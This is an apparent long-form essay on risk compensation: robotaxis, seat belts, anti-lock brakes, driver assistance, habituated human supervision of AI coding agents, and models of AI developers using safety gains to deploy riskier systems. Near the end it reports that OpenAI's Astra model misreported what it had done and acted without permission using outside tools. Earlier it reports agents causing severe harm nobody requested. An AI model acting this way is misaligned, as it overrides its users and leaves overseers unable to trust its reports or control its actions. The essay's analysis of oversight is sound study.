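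Los Angeles Uber and Lyft drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data firm Gridwise described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Displacement by Waymo could explain this, but so could a general decline in demand. YipitData's figures suggest that demand did decline, because people who never rode in a Waymo were also taking fewer Ubers. Neither source measures what share of robotaxi rides replaced trips in a human-driven car, so the ride-hailing survey still provides the best available guess.

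### From crash rates to injuries avoided

With these figures we can make a rough estimate for one mile of a passenger's journey. Let the human injury-crash rate per mile be 1, which makes Waymo's 0.18. Passengers are aboard for 53.6 percent of the miles, so each occupied mile takes 1.87 miles of driving. The risk per occupied mile is

> **0.18 ÷ 0.536 = 0.34**

or 34 percent of the risk of a private car, which has no empty miles. Deadheading alone has cut the saving from 0.82 to 0.66.

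Now suppose that only 47 percent of the occupied miles replace travel by car, as the survey suggests, and that the rest replace activities with no risk at all. Each occupied mile then prevents 0.47 units of harm and causes 0.34, which leaves a saving of

> **0.47 − 0.34 = 0.13**

The offset share is about 84 percent, so total injuries still fall, but only by about 16 percent of what we would expect from the crash rate alone. Injuries would rise if fewer than about a third of the occupied miles replaced car travel.

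| What the occupied miles replace | Harm avoided per mile | Harm caused per mile | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars only | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 47% private cars, the rest riskless | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 34% private cars, the rest riskless | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 23.5% private cars, 23.5% ride-hailing, the rest riskless | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Ride-hailing only | 1.67 | 0.34 | 1.33 |

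The 0.13 figure rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Every way of travelling carries some risk. Per mile, walking and cycling are more dangerous for the traveller than riding in a car, though walkers and cyclists seldom injure anyone else. A carpool also uses a car, and if a friend would have made a special trip to drive the passenger, the robotaxi replaces a full car trip and perhaps the friend's drive home. The survey also counted trips, but injuries depend on miles. Since longer rides were less likely to replace transit, walking or cycling, car travel probably makes up more than 47 percent of the distance.

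The result changes most when a robotaxi replaces ride-hailing. If an Uber driver covers 40 percent of the miles without a passenger, each occupied mile requires 1.67 miles of human driving. Assuming again that the Uber driver is an average driver, replacing that driving with a robotaxi saves a net 1.33, compared with the original 0.82. Deadheading therefore seriously reduces the benefit when a robotaxi replaces somebody's own car, but hardly matters when it replaces a service that also drives empty miles.

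Other assumptions favour Waymo. The crash rate covers all of its cities, but the occupancy figure is for California only. If half the miles are empty, as in the latest quarter, the pessimistic saving falls from 0.13 to 0.11. The correction for human crashes not reported to the police matters more. Without it, Waymo's advantage is 74 percent instead of 82, the risk per occupied mile is 0.49, and the pessimistic saving disappears. The benefit is more certain for crashes with a serious injury or death, where the cars' rate is 95 percent lower and the saving is still 0.38 in the worst case.

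### When people leave the safer option

Displacement can also raise total harm when people give up a safe option for a more dangerous one. After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove long distances instead of flying, although flying is far safer per mile. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, compared road deaths over the following twelve months with the pattern in earlier years and estimated that about 1,500 additional people had died, compared with the 246 passengers and crew killed aboard the four planes.

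In *Driving Fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) adjusted for trends, weather and road conditions and estimated 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps as many as 2,300 in all. For the last three months of 2001, their monthly figure implies almost three times as many deaths as the 353 Gigerenzer had estimated earlier. There is also some dispute about the cause. Su and colleagues (2009) found the rise mainly in the Northeast, where citations for drunk and drugged driving had also gone up, and proposed that stress made people near the attacks drive worse. The switch to driving seems likely to have killed a large number of people, but there is no agreed figure.

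This could happen even if planes and cars stayed as safe per mile as before. The same reasoning applies to rules that make a safer machine scarce or expensive. If a city limits robotaxis at night and some of their passengers drive home drunk instead, robotaxi crash records won't include the resulting harm.

The painkiller OxyContin is a closer parallel because the safety measure itself drove people away. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pill with a version much harder to crush or dissolve, and so harder to snort or inject. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared American states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. The states where it had been most common had the largest drop in misuse and, immediately afterwards, the largest rise in heroin deaths.

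In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found the same switch. Opioid consumption stopped rising the month the pill was reformulated, and heroin deaths began to climb a month later, rising faster where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. A nationwide increase in the heroin supply alone would not so easily explain this timing and geography. The researchers concluded that each opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death, an offset share of about 100 percent that a count of overdoses from the new pill alone would have missed.

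### More polyps, but fewer cancers?

In medicine, a better detector can increase treatment without bringing in new patients. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over five to ten years, but others, such as most hyperplastic polyps, are harmless. AI software can now analyze the video and mark possible polyps, so the doctor misses fewer.

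The largest analysis reviewed in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. With AI, the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, was 20 percent higher, and doctors missed 55 percent fewer adenomas. But they also removed hyperplastic polyps 39 percent more often. Removing these harmless growths doesn't benefit the patient, and each removal carries a small risk of bleeding or of a hole in the bowel wall.

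Not every trial found this side effect. A Danish trial with 795 participants found no significant increase in the removal of harmless growths. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) reports that an Italian trial with more than 1,000 participants found no significant increase either. Single trials of this size can miss a moderate increase, so the pooled result is probably a better estimate of the average effect, though the effect may well vary with the software and with how selective the doctor is.

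It is much less clear whether finding these additional adenomas prevents cancer. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that each additional percentage point in the adenoma detection rate is associated with a 3 percent lower risk of cancer after a colonoscopy. In the Danish trial, AI raised the rate from 46.6 to 59.1 percent. If the relationship held, that 12.5-point increase would prevent about a third of such cancers.

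There is good reason to doubt that this relationship holds when software raises the detection rate. It is based on differences in detection rates in ordinary practice, where a doctor with a high rate is probably thorough in general and finds dangerous growths as well as trivial ones. Software may raise the rate mainly by finding more trivial ones. In one trial with 1,058 participants, doctors found 185 adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres with AI and 102 without it. They found 77 larger adenomas with AI and 58 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

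Puig and Pellisé discuss two trials, the Italian one and a larger one called CADILLAC, in people whose stool test had suggested a problem. In neither trial did doctors using the software find more of the advanced growths most likely to become cancer. Doctors in these programmes already had high detection rates, so there may have been little left to find. The software could do more for doctors who miss a lot, but in the Danish trial the experts improved significantly and the less experienced doctors did not.

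Finding more adenomas also induces demand later, because doctors call patients back for more frequent check-ups once they have found one. Simulations suggest that widespread use of AI could substantially increase these follow-up colonoscopies, with an uncertain net effect on cancer. In 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weighed the trials and simulations and gave the software only a weak recommendation. A large study called ACCEPT is meant to test whether better detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths.

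## Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

People may use a safer machine more, and they may also use it less carefully. *Behavioural adaptation* is any change in behaviour that follows a safety measure, and *risk compensation* is the kind in which people take more risk because they are better protected. Researchers have argued for fifty years about how much of a safety gain risk compensation cancels, starting with a study of American cars that estimated the loss at about 100 percent.

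### Peltzman's calculation

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required new cars to have safety features including seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, and energy-absorbing steering columns. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers would respond by driving more "intensely", which would also endanger pedestrians. Fast, aggressive driving saves time, and fear of injury is one of the things that hold people back, so drivers have less reason to slow down when a crash is less likely to kill them.

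To test this, Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the new rules. He used data from the years before regulation to work out how the death rate varied with income and other factors, projected the rate forward, and compared the projection with actual deaths. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit". According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, driver deaths seemed to have fallen, but pedestrian and cyclist deaths had risen, and the total was unchanged. Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) quotes the conclusion Peltzman was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

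The shift from drivers to pedestrians is the more telling result. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if more pedestrians die, drivers have presumably changed how they drive. But both results depend on the forecast, and any error in it looks like a change in behaviour. Suppose 50,000 people would have died without the rules, and the safety features cut this to 42,500. An economist who had forecast 42,500 deaths without the rules would conclude that the rules had achieved nothing.

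Critics focused on this weakness. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which includes Peltzman's reply, Joksch reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. Joksch also thought some variables were arbitrary and important ones were missing. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) objected to how Peltzman combined different kinds of deaths. For instance, more motorcycles on the road lead to more motorcyclist deaths, however carefully people drive their cars. After correcting for such problems, Robertson concluded that regulation had reduced deaths and saw no sign of riskier driving.

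*Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) showed that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model altered his result. Its analysis suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset.

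Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He adds that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the effect. That fairly describes most of the later debate, although Robertson also found no support for the theory itself.

### Seat belt laws

Laws that require people to wear seat belts allow a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. States without a law show roughly what would have happened in the others without one, so researchers don't have to extrapolate an old trend. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York's law was the first, in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 only New Hampshire had none.

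In a simple comparison, places where more people wore seat belts had more deaths among car occupants, probably because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that came from seat belt laws, whose timing depended mostly on politics. They estimated that raising belt use by 1 percent cut deaths among car occupants by about 0.13 percent. They found no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

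"No significant effect" could be consistent with a fairly large change in driving. In those years about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died annually. If belts would have saved 10 percent of the occupants with no change in driving, drivers could have canceled that gain by crashing about 10 percent more often. That would have killed only about 500 more people outside cars, an increase that might be hard to detect. But occupant deaths clearly fell, and a full offset would have left them almost unchanged.

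The laws nevertheless saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official estimate was 5,536. Measured against that forecast, the offset share is between 46 and 73 percent. Riskier driving could explain the gap, but so could differences between drivers. Cautious people tend to buckle up first, so the last people to comply with a law, or those who never do, may have the most crashes. A forecast that treats all drivers alike would then overestimate the number of lives saved.

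Evans (1991), in *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, found that belt laws had saved about as many lives as expected after allowing for this. On a test track, drivers did not systematically change their speed when they put on or took off a belt. Evans judged the offset share for belts to lie between a loss of 10 percent and a bonus of 20 percent. A bonus is possible because fastening a belt might remind people that they could crash.

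Some studies do find an offset. Cohen and Einav cite two earlier studies that found belt laws increased deaths among people outside cars. Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, analysed individual accident reports and concluded that both aggressive and inattentive driving increase as conditions become safer, though such reports leave out drivers who didn't crash. In Italy, Benedettini and Nicita (2011) studied a licence system that deducted points for each offence. Accidents fell overall, but drivers complied selectively, mainly by wearing belts, and the study found significant offsetting effects on deaths among people outside cars. The system penalised many offences at once, so these effects are hard to attribute to belts. On balance, a partial offset from seat belts is possible, but a full one is very unlikely.

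### Do people restore a fixed level of risk?

Ordinary risk compensation implies only that some of the gain from a safety measure disappears. In 1982, the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, *risk homeostasis*. As Cohen and Einav summarise it, people have a fixed target for their risk of death and adjust their driving to stay at it. If Wilde was right, the offset share is 100 percent for every safety measure that leaves the target unchanged.

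The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib, compares safety with a price cut. When something becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, but they don't necessarily spend more in total. Similarly, drivers who face half the danger may speed up without doubling their chance of a crash. Henderson once slowed from 65 or 70 miles per hour to 55, as many people would, while his daughter unbuckled her seat belt to fetch a book. This shows that people respond to risk, but not that they respond by exactly enough to cancel the change.

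The statistician R. J. Smeed made much the same point in 1949. He accepted that better roads tempt people to drive faster but saw no reason why accidents should always return to exactly the old number. The measures that Evans reviewed support his view, since their offset shares range from roughly zero to above 100 percent.

Homeostasis also requires people to know how safe they are. Most drivers don't know whether their doors contain steel beams to protect them in a side impact. They could in theory learn that death rates had fallen and then drive less carefully, but Evans thought any such effect would be microscopic. Wilde's defenders can always reply that the target level of risk has changed, but nobody can observe that target, so the theory is very hard to test.

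### When do people compensate?

The best experiment tested anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. They shorten stopping distances in most conditions and help the driver keep control. An analysis of German crashes had predicted that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. Researchers in Munich then randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Evans reports that drivers with the brakes had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, with no net change. They seemed to take more risks on snow and ice than the brakes justified.

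Total harm probably fell despite this apparent full offset, because the additional crashes were milder than those the brakes prevented, but it fell by less than expected. The trial also can't rule out that the brakes prevented some severe crashes. Researchers would need several hundred severe crashes in each group to distinguish a 10 to 15 percent reduction from chance, and a taxi fleet is unlikely to have that many.

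Evans and Herman changed how fast a car could accelerate and asked drivers to say when they would no longer pull out in front of an oncoming vehicle. The faster setting gave drivers an extra half-second of safety, but they accepted smaller gaps that used up 0.37 seconds of it, offsetting 74 percent of the gain. In Sweden, drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than other drivers but still kept a larger margin before skidding.

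At painted pedestrian crossings, extra risk-taking may more than cancel the protection. Over five years, cars hit 177 people on 400 painted crossings and 31 on 400 unpainted ones. After adjusting for the larger number of people who used the painted crossings, pedestrians were still about twice as likely to be hit there. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. The kinds of people who choose a painted crossing, such as the very old, may account for part of the difference.

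The racing series NASCAR required its drivers to wear a device that restrains the head and neck in a crash. The Fraser Institute quotes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, who found that the rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race. Whether the rule made racing safer therefore depends on whether one counts accidents or injured drivers.

| Measure | Does the user notice it in normal use? | What does taking more risk gain? | Estimated offset share |
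|---|---|---|---|
| Beams in car doors | No | Time | About 0 |
| Seat belts | Yes, but they don't change how the car drives | Time | −20% to 10% |
| Faster acceleration | Yes | Time | 74% of the safety margin |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Yes | Time and perhaps fares | About 100% of crashes, less of total harm |
| Painted crossings | Yes | Time and effort | Possibly over 100% |
| Head restraints in racing | Yes | A better place in the race | Over 100% of accidents, but little of serious injuries |

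People can only compensate for protection they notice, and only by changing something they control, such as their speed or how closely they watch the road. They also need a reason to take more risk. These conditions explain why hidden beams and better brakes have different effects, but not the effect of seat belts, which drivers notice and could exploit by driving faster.

The difference may be that brakes help a driver avoid a crash, while a belt only makes the crash less harmful. A driver with better brakes feels the benefit at every stop and soon learns how much later they can brake. A belt gives no such feedback, and a crash still wrecks the car and probably hurts. Racing drivers don't fit this pattern, but they compete for prizes, usually in cars that belong to a team, so injury is an unusually large part of what they stand to lose in a crash.

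### Cars that steer while the driver watches

*Partial automation*, in which the car steers and brakes while a human driver must keep watching, meets all of these conditions. Drivers switch it on themselves and can see it working, and it gives them a chance to rest or look at a phone. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, has used insurance claims to look for its effect. IIHS (2024) describes the results for two makes of car that had been on the road for years.

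In Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, a collision warning with automatic emergency braking cut claims for damage to other vehicles by 8 percent. Adding Nissan's partial automation brought no further benefit. In BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, the warning and braking cut these claims by 13 percent. Cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead was associated with a larger reduction of 25 percent, but partial automation again added no significant benefit.

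Claims data don't record whether a system was on or what kind of road a crash happened on, so minor collisions in town could hide a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police reports from 17 states and looked only at the types of crash the technology might prevent. At first, partial automation seemed to work. Rogues that had it were involved in 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without any crash avoidance systems, while those with everything except lane centering were involved in 54 percent fewer.

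But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little use for the system. The difference was also greatest in the dark, and the automated Rogues were more likely to have good headlights. Cicchino concluded that something else about the cars or their owners, possibly the headlights, explained the result. The newest cars in the study were five years old by 2024, so later systems may do better. According to IIHS, an earlier HLDI analysis found that Tesla's Autopilot lowered claims for damage to the insured car but had no other benefit.

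Driver inattention may be cancelling out a real benefit from driver-assistance systems, or the systems may prevent few crashes. We can't tell which from insurance claims. IIHS warns that the technology can give drivers a false sense of security and bore them until they stop paying attention, which would fit the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

Automatic emergency braking produces much clearer results. Combined with a collision warning, it halves rear-end crashes, while the warning alone reduces them by 27 percent, according to HLDI's *Advanced driver assistance*. Versions that recognise pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 percent. The system brakes only in an emergency, so most drivers rarely notice it and have little chance to learn to rely on it. This fits the theory, but the system would probably outperform partial automation anyway, because engineers designed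 it specifically to prevent crashes.

### Supervising AI agents

People can also decide how closely to supervise AI agents. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before most actions unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

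Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also be setting harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who approve nothing in advance can interrupt a mistake only if they notice it in time.

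The change could well reflect justified trust. A user who has seen hundreds of good results has some evidence that the agent is reliable, and checking everything takes a lot of time. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study in which programmers spent 22.4 percent of their time verifying AI output. At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Supervising a better agent less closely is sensible if the remaining risk is small.

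But risk compensation would produce the same change. Users notice that the agent has become more reliable, they control how much they check, and checking less saves time. They may also misjudge the risk. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe it was secure. Similarly, clinicians who use diagnostic software can accept a wrong output that they would have rejected on their own. Developers also face a temptation to take more risks when they decide what to release.

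In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by studying how people review code that AI agents submit to public software projects. They followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. The approval rate for human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

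Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated and stopped looking carefully. They argue that people whose trust was justified would approve more but still inspect as thoroughly as before. The fall in comments is weak evidence for habituation, because reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if the agents had improved.

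A more direct test is to insert a known danger and see who catches it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. This decline looks like inattention, because a good record can justify trusting an agent's routine commands but not approving an obviously destructive one. However, the testers had none of their own work at stake and might have been more careful if they had.

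Ordinary users approve 97 percent of permission requests. This isn't necessarily careless, since most requests are harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently review decisions they think matter.

Anthropic responded by making an automatic check the default for many customers. In the same test, the check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, letting 116 through, compared with 910 under human approval. Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. Business customers who use the check produce about 25 percent more code submissions, far less than an eightfold increase. But submissions are a poor measure of exposure if people also leave agents running for hours on riskier work, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

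To tell justified trust from risk compensation, researchers would need to track how often agents do serious, unrequested harm in tasks of similar difficulty as users gain experience and models improve. If the harm falls as much as expected from the improvement in the models, people are relaxing their supervision only where it is safe. If it falls by less, looser supervision is offsetting some of the safety gain. Planting errors in the agents' work would show whether users still notice the important ones.

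Anthropic reported that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. These figures don't measure how common such harm was across all sessions, and because users chose their own settings, the two groups may have been doing different work. A company could address both problems by assigning the default setting at random and counting harm per user, including harm from tasks that people would otherwise not have given to an agent.

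## Can safety work lead developers to deploy more dangerous systems?

An AI developer with better safety methods can release a more capable system at the same risk, much as a driver with better brakes can brake later. The developer's choice has wider consequences than the driver's because it affects everyone the system could harm. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, so they need to know whether work on preventing such a catastrophe makes it less likely or leads developers to build more dangerous systems.

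### Trammell's model

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell analysed a simple case with a single developer. *S* is the amount of safety work that other people have done. *C* is how capable the developer's system is and how widely the developer deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the chance that it is safe is

> **survival = e^(−*C*/*S*)**

Survival is certain when *C* is zero. It becomes less likely as *C* grows, but more safety work slows the decline. The developer gives a catastrophe a value of 0 and a safe outcome a value of *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without the system is than the catastrophe. Trammell measures *C* by what it is worth to the developer, so each unit adds one unit of value by definition. The developer chooses *C* to maximise

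> **expected value = e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)**

At the best choice, a little more capability gains exactly as much as it loses through added risk, so the derivative with respect to *C* is zero:

> **e^(−*C*/*S*) × [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*] = 0, which gives *C* = *S* − *k***

If *S* is less than *k*, the developer deploys nothing. Otherwise, putting this choice back into the first formula gives

> **survival = e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*))**

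If *k* is positive, which only means that the developer prefers having no system to a catastrophe, more safety work makes survival less likely. With *k* = 1, the developer deploys nothing at *S* = 1, and survival is certain. At *S* = 2 it chooses *C* = 1, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. At *S* = 10 it chooses *C* = 9, and the chance falls to 41 percent. If *C* had stayed at 1, raising *S* from 2 to 10 would have increased the chance of survival from 61 to 90 percent, so the offset share is about 167 percent.

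Safety work can lead a developer to deploy a more dangerous system because it reduces how much each added unit of capability lowers the chance of survival. One more unit of *C* raises the value of a safe outcome by a fraction 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a fraction 1/*S*. The developer increases *C* until the two fractions are equal, so when *S* doubles, *C* + *k* doubles too. Since *k* stays the same, *C* more than doubles. With *k* = 1, going from *S* = 2 to *S* = 4 takes *C* from 1 to 3, and the ratio *C*/*S*, which determines the risk, rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If *k* were zero, the chance of survival would be 37 percent at any level of safety work.

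The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards, since its expected value rises from 1.2 at *S* = 2 to 4.1 at *S* = 10. But suppose someone else gains just as much from the system and values life without it at 20, while the developer values it at 1. That person's expected value falls from 12.7 to 11.8 over the same range, and would have been 20 if the developer had deployed nothing.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

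The exact survival curve is not essential. Trammell also tried survival = 1 − *C*²/*S*, and with *k* = 0 the chance of survival is then two thirds regardless of safety work. It matters much more that the benefit of capability has no upper limit. In practice, the technology of the day limits what a developer can gain, even if it ignores safety completely. Suppose *C* cannot exceed 9:

| Safety work *S* | Choice of *C*, no limit | Survival, no limit | Choice of *C*, limit of 9 | Survival, limit of 9 |
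|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 9 | 41% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 9 | 64% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% | 9 | 91% |

Survival now falls and then rises as safety work increases. Once the developer reaches the limit, it can't use further safety gains to increase capability, so they all go to reducing risk. If safety work starts at *S* = 2, it must increase ninefold, to 18, before survival returns to 61 percent.

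Trammell explains the U shape with aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do today. Early improvements therefore led to more deaths by making flying attractive. Later ones made each flight much safer, because passengers would gain little from more reckless flying beyond a few minutes and a slightly cheaper ticket. NASCAR drivers have more to gain from recklessness, since a little more speed can win a race. The parallel with aviation is loose because some passengers would otherwise have driven, which is more dangerous, and Trammell's model doesn't include this kind of displacement.

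The model also assumes that the developer reacts to safety work at once. If the developer has already fixed *C* when the safety work arrives, it can't offset any of the reduction in risk. Real developers respond after a delay, and in the meantime risk is lower. The delay also makes the effect hard to observe, because a researcher who sees no change in the months after publishing a safety method can't tell whether one is still coming. But the model may be too optimistic, because a developer might also cut its own safety work when outsiders do more.

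Developers may also misjudge the risk. If a developer always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 10, it picks 19 instead of 9, and the chance of survival drops from 41 to 15 percent. More safety work still lowers that chance, but it starts out much lower. The offset grows if developers overestimate how much each new advance helps, and shrinks if they underestimate it.

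### Are developers holding back?

This applies only to developers that safety concerns restrain. One reader of Trammell's analysis objected that AI developers were not holding back much and might never do so. In the model, a developer that isn't holding back is already at the limit of what it can build, so safety work can only reduce risk. Trammell largely agreed about the situation in 2024 but expected it to change. The greater a system's potential benefits and dangers, the more likely its developer is to stop well short of what it could build.

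There is some evidence of restraint, mostly from OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI paused to secure its research systems after an incident involving Hugging Face, another AI company, and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might be extremely good at hacking. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. As of August, OpenAI had not said when that run would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covered.

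On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes this as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

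These decisions show that safety concerns can delay a release, but not that they make developers release models far less capable than they could build. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to drop it. The company said it would focus on the safety of future models that it expected to be even more capable, and it released one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Apart from the suspended training run, the known delays amount to weeks or perhaps a couple of months. That is more restraint than Trammell's critic saw in 2024, but probably not enough for the model's most extreme results to apply.

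Restraint is also only a precondition for risk compensation. To demonstrate it, we would need a case in which better safety led a developer to release something more dangerous. The first Astra model comes close. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that with the right tools the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking ability, and the company strengthened its safeguards for the release. If OpenAI had followed its own rules, it would presumably not have released the model without them. So the safeguards probably did allow a more dangerous system onto the market. Whether total risk rose depends on how well they work and on what rival companies would have released anyway.

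### What competition adds

Trammell's developer has no rivals, whereas the companies modeled in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) compete to build a risky technology. Each company can build a better-performing system if it accepts a higher chance of disaster. A safety breakthrough makes a system with the same performance safer. But a company can also use the breakthrough to improve performance at the old level of risk, or even to take more risk than before. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, explains that competition can cancel the entire safety benefit this way.

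An invented contest, simpler than their model, shows how. Two companies compete for a fixed prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. Only the winner deploys its system, which is safe with probability e^(−*C*/*S*), as in Trammell's model. Both companies regard losing as no better than catastrophe. Company 1 then maximises

> ***C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂) × e^(−*C*₁/*S*)**

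When neither company can do better by changing its choice, both choose *C* = *S*/2. The chance of survival is then e^(−1/2), or 61 percent, however much safety work anyone does. With five companies it falls to 45 percent. If the loser gets half the value of winning whenever the winner's system is safe, two companies are more careful and survival is 78 percent, but safety work still makes no difference to it. The extra capability also gains the companies nothing, because the prize is no larger and neither is more likely to win it.

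In the model of Trager and colleagues, a safety breakthrough can raise total risk if it improves safety at all levels of performance and a particular mathematical formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers both conditions restrictive and thinks the result is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Trammell, by contrast, considers an offset above 100 percent normal when a developer is far from its limit. Trammell's survival formula includes something like the first condition, since it assumes that safety work helps at every level of capability. The models also start from different situations, as Trammell's developer may deploy nothing until the system is safe enough, whereas the companies in Trager and colleagues' model are already competing.

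In both models, a safety breakthrough always reduces risk if companies are already building the best-performing systems they can. Oddly, this implies that safety work is most reliably useful when companies care least about safety. When they care somewhat, a small breakthrough may only encourage them to push performance further, and only a large one is sure to reduce risk. The web app leaves out the possibility that safety research also helps engineers raise the performance limit.

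Other theoretical work suggests that fear of disaster can hold back a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. A permanent race is possible when the risk is low, but not when it is high. A safety advance that made a high risk low could therefore restart a race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that public subsidies for the more careful companies do not reliably improve safety unless those companies are much more careful than their rivals.

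All these models assume that developers respond to the level of risk, but an experiment casts some doubt on that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The maximum risk differed across three versions of the game. Players' unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk or their general attitude to risk. If developers behave like this, they won't take more risks in response to a safety advance, so more of its benefit will remain, but they also won't become more careful as the danger grows. However, the players were not running AI companies, and the risk in the game fell on them alone.

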